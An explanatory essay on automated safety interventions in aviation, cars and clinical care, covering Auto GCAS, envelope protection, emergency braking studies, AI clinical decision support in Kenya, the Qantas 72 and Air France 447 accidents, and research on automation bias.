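The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest government count, crediting the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier article from the laboratory put the total at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The two highest counts are undated. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing expansion and upgrades but gives no newer total.

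Some of the differences reflect when each organisation last updated its page. Others come from disagreement about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes this disagreement over three incidents involving the F-22 fighter. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted one, following an analysis by a different Defense Department safety office.

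In the incident that both counted, the system pulled a disoriented pilot's jet out of an inverted dive over Alaska in 2020. In a 2016 incident, it only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered manually. The Safety Center included this incident because the pilot had been unaware of the descent and, without the alert, would probably have gone below the minimum altitude or hit the water. The F-22's version also uses a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. Lockheed Martin lacked the data for its usual analysis.

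Counting a save therefore means judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious and seconds from the ground, but harder when the pilot might have looked up in time. Even so, the total has already passed 10, the number of lives Shapiro says the Air Force expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

Other air forces are adopting such protection. The Israeli newspaper *Maariv* (2026) reported in December that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system for its F-16s that takes over even if the pilot is unconscious.

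### Crashes it did not prevent

The Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, but about a third of the Air Force's F-16s did not have it when Popular Science published its article. One F-16 without it crashed in a Michigan forest on the night of 8 December 2020. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that the pilot had become disoriented and did not recover effectively from a steepening dive. At 7,500 feet, an immediate 7 g pull with the wings level would have recovered the jet in about 2,000 feet.

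The jet had an older system that could only warn the pilot. It measured height with a radar on the aircraft's belly, which could not track the ground when the jet was tilted too far. The jet was tilted beyond that limit from the start of the upset until impact, so the pilot would have received no warning, even though a disoriented pilot most needs one in that kind of attitude.

Auto GCAS might not have helped either, because it depends on navigation data and is designed not to act when a supporting system has failed. The jet's satellite receiver was not tracking any satellites, and the pilot had been trying to realign the inertial navigation system in flight. The investigators named the satellite problem as a contributing factor, so a single fault could have both distracted the pilot and disabled the protection. Navigation can also fail completely. In December 2023, an F-16 off South Korea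 lost its main and backup navigation systems in bad weather, and the pilot ejected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024).

Another pilot died in April 2018, after losing consciousness during a descending half-loop that began at about 5,500 feet. The pilot, a member of the Thunderbirds display team, began to move the controls again about one second before impact. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the crash to the loss of consciousness. This death is harder to classify because the report's executive summary does not mention Auto GCAS, and so does not establish whether the system failed, was off or was absent.

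Auto GCAS also does not prevent collisions between aircraft, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. The Research Laboratory has tested a combined system for both ground and midair collisions, but it said in its earlier article that the jets still lacked a suitable data link for sharing their positions.

### Limiting commands continuously

Airliners use a different kind of protection, called flight envelope protection. An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it remains controllable and structurally sound. The system keeps the aircraft inside this range by limiting what the pilots can command, instead of waiting for a crisis and taking over.

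On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. If the pilot holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft banks to 67 degrees and no further. The computers also limit how far the nose can rise or drop and how much load a maneuver can put on the aircraft. If the pilot holds the stick fully back, the computers keep the wing's angle to the oncoming air below the point where the wing stalls, or loses much of its lift.

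Hobbs and colleagues describe a mathematical method that works in a similar way, called *active set invariance filtering*. If *u*₀ is the command that the operator wants, the machine chooses the command *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*₀‖²

among all the commands that keep the vehicle safe. If *u*₀ is safe, the machine leaves it alone. If not, it makes the smallest change that will do. The intervention is smoother than a sudden switch to a backup, but it generally takes more computing.

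Auto GCAS and envelope protection guard against different errors. The A320's envelope protection does not stop a pilot from flying into a hillside at a normal speed and angle. Auto GCAS prevents such a crash, but it acts only in the last seconds before the crash would happen.

Envelope protection also depends on accurate measurements of airspeed and of the angle at which air meets the wing. If the computers find these unreliable, they withdraw some or all of the protections and leave the pilots with more direct control. *Overview of Risk Mitigation for Safety-Critical Computer-Based Systems*, a NASA report (Torres-Pomales, 2015), gives the general principle that a safety-critical system should stop rather than behave arbitrarily. A function that stops is said to have *failed passive*, and one that acts wrongly to have *failed active*.

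Switching off makes sense for a protective function, because the pilots can still fly without it, but the controls themselves cannot be switched off. Torres-Pomales cites a requirement that electronic steering in a car never be out of service for more than 50 milliseconds. An airliner's computers must therefore drop the protection while keeping the control surfaces working. But pilots then lose the protection when their instruments may also be misleading them, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

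### How many sensors, and how should they vote?

A machine with one sensor often cannot tell a false reading from a real emergency. The anti-stall software on the original Boeing 737 MAX, for example, acted on one sensor at a time. With two sensors, a machine can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With three, it can reject the reading that differs from the other two or use the middle value.

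The voting rule also affects which errors the machine makes. Suppose that each sensor misses one real danger in 1,000 and falsely detects danger on one safe occasion in 1,000, and that the errors are independent. The rates per million would be:

| Rule for intervening | Missed interventions per million dangerous occasions | False interventions per million safe occasions |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor detects danger | 1,000 | 1,000 |
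| Either of two detects danger | 1 | about 2,000 |
| Both of two detect danger | about 2,000 | 1 |
| At least two of three detect danger | about 3 | about 3 |

A third sensor greatly reduces both kinds of error, which is why critical aircraft systems often have three. But if a tenth of each sensor's errors came from a common cause, such as ice affecting all three, the two-out-of-three rule would produce at least 100 errors of each kind per million instead of three. Two sensors that are wrong in the same way can also outvote the correct one.

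Some machines can tolerate false interventions better than missed ones. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, in which false interventions must be very rare, with lift doors. Lift doors should have a sensitive trigger, because reopening for no reason is a small nuisance, while failing to detect a person can injure someone.

### Override and announcement

The A320's normal limits are hard protections. Boeing chose soft protection for the 777, whose controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit. Hard protection helps when a pilot pulls back in panic. Soft protection lets the pilot exceed the limit in an emergency where doing so is less dangerous than staying within it.

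Auto GCAS takes full control but lets the pilot interrupt. This does no harm when the pilot is unconscious, but a disoriented pilot might feel that the aircraft was rolling the wrong way and cancel a correct recovery, much as a driver in Itoh's experiment misread the stiffened steering wheel. Pilots can also start the recovery themselves, which helps when they realise that something is wrong but cannot tell which way is up.

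Pilots are less likely to resist an intervention if they recognise it. Auto GCAS signals to pilots when a recovery starts and ends, and marks on the display in front of them give information about the system. It flies the same manoeuvre they learn in training. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity contributed to pilots' positive view of the system, even though a path calculated for each emergency might sometimes have been more efficient.

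Continuous protection is harder to signal to pilots because it has no obvious beginning. On the 777, pilots feel the controls get heavier near a limit. The A320's sidestick gives no such feedback, so its pilots depend on their displays and on warnings. Small green marks show the limits on bank and pitch, and amber crosses replace them when the protection is lost.

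## How much harm do such machines prevent?

The Air Force can individually count many of the crashes its ground collision avoidance system has prevented. This is rarely possible with cars and clinics, because nobody can be sure what the driver or clinician would have done without the machine, and usually nobody records the event. Researchers instead compare crashes or treatment results with and without the machine, and their answers depend heavily on what they count.

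### Rear-end crashes

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras and other sensors to detect an imminent collision, then applies the brakes. The largest studies of it come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One of them, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

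The records show whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not how far people drove it. The researchers therefore used a method called *quasi-induced exposure*. They counted the crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead, which AEB should prevent, and those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which AEB should not affect. The second count stands in for the amount of driving. If *S* is the first count and *C* the second, the reduction in crashes is

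1 − (*S*₁/*C*₁) / (*S*₀/*C*₀)

where 1 marks cars with AEB and 0 marks cars without it. Suppose that for every 100 times another vehicle hits them from behind, cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and cars with AEB do so 51 times. The reduction is then 49%. The researchers also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the car's model year.

Their actual estimate was 49%. It rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023, so the systems seem to have improved. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) breaks the estimates down by the worst injury in each crash and covers two other kinds of system:

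| System and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB: hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% fewer | 55.3% fewer | 41.8% fewer |
| Pedestrian AEB: hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% fewer* | 7.9% fewer | 10.0% fewer |
| Lane departure warning only: leaving the road | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
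| Warning and lane keeping: leaving the road | 5.3% fewer | 9.2% fewer | no significant change |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring: leaving the road | 4.4% fewer | 10.6% fewer | 12% fewer |

*Crashes with a reported or possible injury only.

AEB reduced fatal and serious rear-end crashes less than it reduced milder ones. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not designed to handle. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in fatal and serious crashes is 36% to 47%, so the benefit is well established, but there were too few fatal crashes to analyse separately.

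This method may overstate the benefit of AEB, because a car that brakes sharply, especially for no reason, may be hit from behind. Those crashes would increase *C*₁. If AEB made equipped cars 10% more likely to be hit from behind, a true reduction of 44% would appear as 49%. However, NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* describes a separate analysis that used the mileage of individual vehicles. It estimated a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the crash-based method, so this bias is probably small.

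The estimates measure the effect of installing AEB, whether or not drivers left it on. Every car with AEB in these studies also had a forward collision warning, so the estimates combine the effects of warning and braking. They cannot show how much braking adds to warning, which was the comparison in Inagaki and Sheridan's model.

The lane systems allow a rough version of that comparison. A warning alone had no significant effect on how often cars left the road, while systems that also steered had a small effect. This fits the theory that intervening prevents more accidents than warning, but the difference is slight, and drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other features.

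### Pedestrians and darkness

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works better in rear-end crashes than in crashes with pedestrians or cyclists, which are more likely to kill. In the PARTS data, cars hit the vehicle ahead in about 583,000 crashes, of which about 1% were fatal or serious. They hit pedestrians or cyclists in about 17,000 recorded injury crashes, of which almost a third were fatal or serious. The two types produced nearly the same number of fatal or serious crashes, about 5,700 and 5,500.

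Applying the estimated reductions to these counts gives a rough idea of the harm prevented. Cars with AEB had 1,064 fatal or serious rear-end crashes. Without it they would have had about 1,830, so it prevented about 760. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 1,268 fatal or serious crashes with pedestrians or cyclists. Without it they would have had about 1,410, so it prevented about 140.

An earlier study found a much larger benefit for pedestrians. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars with and without pedestrian AEB among models that offered it as an option. Cars with the system had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes, according to *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), a summary by IIHS, the insurer-funded institute behind the study. The upper end of the PARTS confidence interval is 13%. The studies covered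 different vehicles and years, and buyers who pay for an optional safety feature may drive more carefully, but it is unclear whether these differences explain the gap.

The 27% is also an average over different conditions. At night on roads without streetlights, IIHS found no difference between cars with and without the system. Darkness can impair both the driver and the machine, as low sun did in the earlier example.

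Slippery surfaces are also a problem, as they were at Talerddig. PARTS found that AEB was less effective in bad weather, on poor road surfaces and for older drivers. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of the rear-end crashes on wintry roads, on curves and among older drivers. This analysis did not estimate effectiveness, but it suggests conditions in which the systems may need improvement.

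### High speeds and turning cars

Track tests can isolate situations that crash records combine. The motoring organisation AAA has tested AEB repeatedly and found clear progress in the simplest case, a car directly ahead. AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024) reports that 2024 models avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph, while 2017 and 2018 models avoided 51%.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is less effective at intersections. AAA (2022) found that two kinds of intersection crash, in which one car hits the side of another or turns left across oncoming traffic, accounted for 39% of deaths in a broad class of two-car crashes. Streetsblog USA (2022) reported that AEB prevented no crashes of either type in AAA's tests that year.

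By November 2026 some cars had AEB designed for intersections. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that AAA tested four 2026 models with such systems, and all four avoided a crash in standardised left-turn tests. But when another car turned into their path, three of the four hit it. Four cars cannot represent the whole market, but the results suggest that success in a standard test may not carry over to a slightly different manoeuvre.

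Night-time results can depend just as much on details such as clothing. AASHTO Journal reports that when AAA's researchers dressed a pedestrian dummy in high-visibility clothing, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

At higher speeds the machine has less time and must recognise danger from much further away. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 48 metres from 62 mph.

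In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to put automatic emergency braking (AEB) on at least 95% of their new passenger vehicles in the United States, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) confirms that they have now done so. To qualify, a system only had to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems perform far better than this early industry standard required.

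A federal standard would require much more. Cars would have to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph, apply the brakes automatically at up to 90 mph, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The current deadline for major carmakers is September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031. The change is still open to public comment, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision.

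NHTSA bases the proposal partly on preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers. Almost all new cars already have AEB, so a delay would preserve the benefit that PARTS measured but postpone better performance at high speeds and in the dark, where current systems are weakest. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many false interventions carmakers would cause by rushing to meet the standard, and NHTSA gives no figure for this in its announcement.

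### A safety net for Kenyan clinicians

AI Consult applies conditional compensation to medicine. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses it to check the work of clinical officers, who diagnose and treat most patients in Kenyan primary care and often have no senior doctor to consult. Whenever a clinician finishes one part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next, a language model reviews the record so far. It shows a green mark if it detects no problem, a yellow bell with advice that the clinician may ignore, or a red alert that interrupts with a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge. Even after a red alert, the clinician can keep the original decision.

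*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains why the timing of the check matters. The developers first considered running it when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable reversing it. An earlier version ran only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

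Penda tested the new version by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of a random sample. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Per 100 visits, they made roughly 29 diagnostic errors instead of 35, and roughly 49 treatment errors instead of 57.

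These improvements depended on persuading clinicians to act on the alerts. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and not statistically significant. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from the tool.

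The physicians rated care from written records alone, so a clinician who took fuller notes could seem to have given better care. The raters also often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Did patients get better?

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. In a later trial designed to measure patient outcomes properly, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms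 that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

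The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose that failure rates without the tool are 1% at clinic A and 4% at clinic B, and that the tool reduces both by a fifth, to 0.8% and 3.2%. If clinicians without the tool see three-quarters of their patients at A, their overall failure rate is 1.75%. If those with the tool see half their patients at each clinic, their rate is 2%. The tool then looks harmful overall even though it helps at both clinics.

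The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool instead reduced failures by 13%, in line with the reduction in treatment errors in the first study, a trial of this size would have had only about a 12% chance of finding a significant result. That estimate uses the trial's own allowance for differences between clinicians. For the usual 80% chance, the trial would have needed about 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave a similar estimate of 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

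The two studies are therefore consistent, since both found better care in the records and neither found a significant difference in patients' recovery. In the 2,000 visits that the trial's expert panel reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, in unnecessary malaria treatment or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

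Clinicians also ignored much good advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28% of cases. In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, people often did not act fully on a danger the machine had detected.

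Both studies used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models. A newer model might detect more errors and give better advice, but the advice would still help only if clinicians followed it, and researchers would still need a very large trial to measure a small change in a rare outcome.

### Mammograms that radiologists had called normal

Breast cancer screening has an outcome that is easier to count. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women, about 261,000 of whom had AI-supported screening. Two radiologists read each woman's scans. If a radiologist marked a scan as normal but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, a safety-net feature showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

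The safety net alerted radiologists only when they had called a scan normal and the AI rated it suspicious. This happened for 3,959 women, or 1.5% of those screened with AI support. Radiologists accepted the AI's suggestion in 1,077 cases, about 27%, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 19 alerts. Most alerts were therefore false alarms, but looking at a scan again takes little time and a missed cancer can be fatal.

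Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They did not recall more women. This is strong evidence that the system helped them find cancers, although weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because radiologists chose when to use the software. The increase also cannot be credited entirely to the safety net, because the software also labelled clearly normal scans.

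Some of the 204 cancers would have been detected even without the alert. The second radiologist might have caught some of them, and others might have appeared at the next screening in time for successful treatment. Some screen-detected cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The study counted diagnoses, and learning how many deaths they prevented would take many years of follow-up.

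### Why fewer errors need not mean measurably fewer injuries

Errors can be much more common than injuries. In the first Kenyan study, physicians found treatment errors in about 57 of every 100 visits without the tool, while in the later trial treatment failed in about 2 of every 100. Even if errors caused all of these failures, only about one error in 28 led to a failure. Patients often recover despite the wrong treatment, or return before they suffer lasting harm.

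AI Consult prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits. If these were as dangerous as the average error, it prevented at most about 2.5 treatment failures per 1,000 visits. That is well within the range Agweyu and colleagues estimated, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would still be up to 1,000 fewer failures annually. So a benefit can be large enough to justify a tool that costs four cents per patient but too small for a trial of 9,000 patients to detect.

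Some errors are more dangerous than others, and a machine may be best at preventing the mild ones. Automatic emergency braking reduced crashes with minor injuries by 57% and fatal or serious ones by 42%. If a medical tool mainly corrects incomplete notes, it could greatly reduce the number of recorded errors and hardly affect patients' health. A tool that catches a few dangerous prescriptions could greatly benefit patients while hardly reducing the number of recorded errors.

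Some harm also appears too late for a study to count. NPR describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought it was a cold until a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would have sent him home without the alert. His cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and a follow-up call might then have recorded the visit as a success.

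## What goes wrong when a machine stands ready to help?

Crash records and clinical trials measure a machine's net effect, which can hide the accidents it helps to cause. Two of the best-documented such accidents involved Airbus A330 airliners and happened within eight months of each other. On one flight the computers acted on a false reading, and on the other they correctly rejected their readings and stopped assisting the pilots, who then lost control. Machines can also do harm more slowly, by changing how people work.

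### Qantas Flight 72: acting on false data

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising towards Perth in clear weather when its nose dropped without warning. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew, 12 of them seriously. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers had reacted to a stall that was not happening.

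The A330's envelope protection lowers the nose if the wing's angle to the oncoming air, called the *angle of attack*, gets too large. Three sensors measure the angle, and each reports through its own data unit. About two minutes before the drop, one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. It had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, but investigators never established why.

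The computers compared the three readings 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the middle reading for more than a second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight. In the meantime, they ignored sensors 1 and 2 for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value. They then went back to averaging those two sensors, and accepted the first new average without comparing it with the third sensor. The spikes got through in four steps:

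1. A spike from sensor 1 made the computers hold the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. A second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out.
4. The computers averaged the false 50.6 degrees with the true 2.3 and got about 26.

Two protective functions responded to that figure. One moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, by 4 degrees, and the other added 6. The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds.

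If the computers had used the middle of the three readings, they would have ignored the spike. Airbus had good reason to avoid that rule, because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle reading wrong too. The design guarded against this common-cause failure but let through false readings from a single faulty unit.

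Duplicate computers did not help either. Each computer had two channels with software written by different teams, but both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels had the same flaw. After the first drop, small timing differences between the channels made the system pass control of the elevators to a second computer. That computer used the same method and pitched the aircraft down again less than three minutes later, though less severely.

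Airbus had missed the problem in its reviews, safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s. Its engineers had considered two units failing in the same way at once, but had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, a rate that ATSB judged to be within the certification limit for a failure of this severity.

Narrow trigger conditions also made a worse outcome very unlikely. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected a unit whose spike lasted that long. The other function worked only at high speed. Airbus has since redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to ATSB (2011).

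### Air France Flight 447: withdrawing help

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three probes, but all were exposed to the same ice and could fail together.

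The autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds no longer agreed. The flight control computers, which ran their own check, detected a sudden fall in measured speed and switched to a mode without stall protection. Because both functions depended on airspeed, the same ice caused the loss of the autopilot and of the protection that would have limited a pilot's mistakes.

It was reasonable for the computers to withdraw, since Qantas 72 shows the harm they can do when they act on false data. But the handover left the pilots to work out what had happened. The captain was on a rest break, and the displays showed the two co-pilots a series of messages about the consequences of the fault, but none about the computers having rejected the airspeed readings. The co-pilots noticed that the speeds were wrong but never started the procedure for that problem. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the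 nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. Within a minute it had left its flight envelope.

Some of the help also came back when it could mislead. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guides the pilot's inputs, disappeared and reappeared several times. Just before the stall, the bars indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA thought this might have made the stall warning less believable.

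That warning still worked, and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The warning then became intermittent, because the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. Designers had included this rule to prevent false warnings, but in a deep stall it meant that lowering the nose, the correct response, could restart the warning, and raising the nose could silence it. At least twice, the pilot at the controls seems to have reacted to the warning by raising the nose.

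No display showed false speeds for more than about a minute. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The crash was still avoidable after the loss of automation. In the remaining mode, the aircraft would nearly hold its height without input, so the pilots needed to make only gentle corrections, mainly to keep the wings level. Crews in 17 similar events survived. But those crews also rarely used the airspeed procedure, and many thought the stall warning did not fit the situation. BEA therefore thought that other crews might also fail to react to a first stall warning.

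The safety case had assumed that pilots would first control the flight path and then identify the fault. BEA pointed out that these steps were not independent, because a crew that lost control of the flight path would also find it harder to understand what was wrong. Human backups are therefore also vulnerable to common-cause failure.

### Decompensation: how automation can hide a growing problem

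The trouble on Air France 447 began suddenly, but automation can also conceal a problem that grows slowly. David Woods, who studies complex systems at Ohio State University, calls this *decompensation*, a term from medicine. A patient's body may compensate for a failing heart for a long time, then deteriorate quickly when it no longer can.

The mechanism is simple. Let *d* be the size of a disturbance and *c* the most the machine can correct. The error that a person can observe is then

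max(0, *d* − *c*)

The fault has no visible effect until the machine reaches its limit. Suppose ice building up on one wing requires another 1% of the available steering control each minute, and the autopilot can use up to 20%. The aircraft flies straight for 20 minutes. The autopilot then disconnects, and the pilot must immediately supply a correction of about 20%, with no sense of how the problem developed. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the pull much earlier.

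Something similar happened to a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific in February 1985. One engine lost power, and the autopilot used the controls to counter the uneven thrust. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. The US National Transportation Safety Board named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

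The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects until the trend is beyond control. She recommended that automation monitor unusual changes and fail obviously, since a gradual decline is harder to notice. This goes against the usual preference for machines that degrade gracefully.

The A330's computers may have hidden a problem in this way even after the autopilot disconnected. In most aircraft, a pilot has to keep pulling back on the controls to hold height as speed falls, and so can feel a stall approaching. In the control mode that remained after the disconnection, the A330's computers made this correction themselves. BEA thought the missing cue might have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the stall.

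Decompensation is mainly a danger with machines that correct continuously, such as an autopilot or a car's lane centring. The F-16's ground collision system does nothing until the last seconds, so it cannot mask a slow change in this way.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's main argument is about operators. Designers often regard them as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. This leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which are likely to be hard. Operators must also monitor the machine and take over if it fails.

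Automation makes both jobs harder. Manual skill fades without use, especially the judgement of when and how much to adjust a control. Knowledge is also harder to recall when it is rarely used. An operator who has only been watching lacks a detailed picture of what the process is doing. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but in an emergency an operator may have only seconds to do it.

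Operators usually take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill and less other work than usual. Monitoring is also difficult. Research on vigilance suggested that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. They also cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster than they do and considers more information.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene. She also noted a concern that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

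Air France 447 fits much of this argument. The co-pilots had received no in-flight training in flying manually or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Their stall exercises had been at low altitude, where they expected the warning and knew what to do. But one accident cannot show how often such failures occur, and Bainbridge offered little quantitative evidence.

Her argument also applies less directly to many forms of conditional compensation. A driver whose car has emergency braking still drives, and so keeps practising, whereas an airline pilot may spend most of a flight watching the autopilot. But the driver could still become complacent.

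### How much do people relax or defer?

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers performed two flight tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. They detected about 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when monitoring was their only task, which suggests that they had shifted their attention to the flight tasks, not lost the ability to notice faults.

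It can be sensible for a person with three tasks to spend less time checking the one that a machine nearly always does correctly. This becomes dangerous when people check so little that they miss obvious signs of failure. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite navigation signal and began estimating its position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours, the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on course. They disregarded lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water, and the ship ran aground.

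*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
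|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In another experiment, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites the finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure is a share of their errors, not the rate at which they accepted wrong advice.

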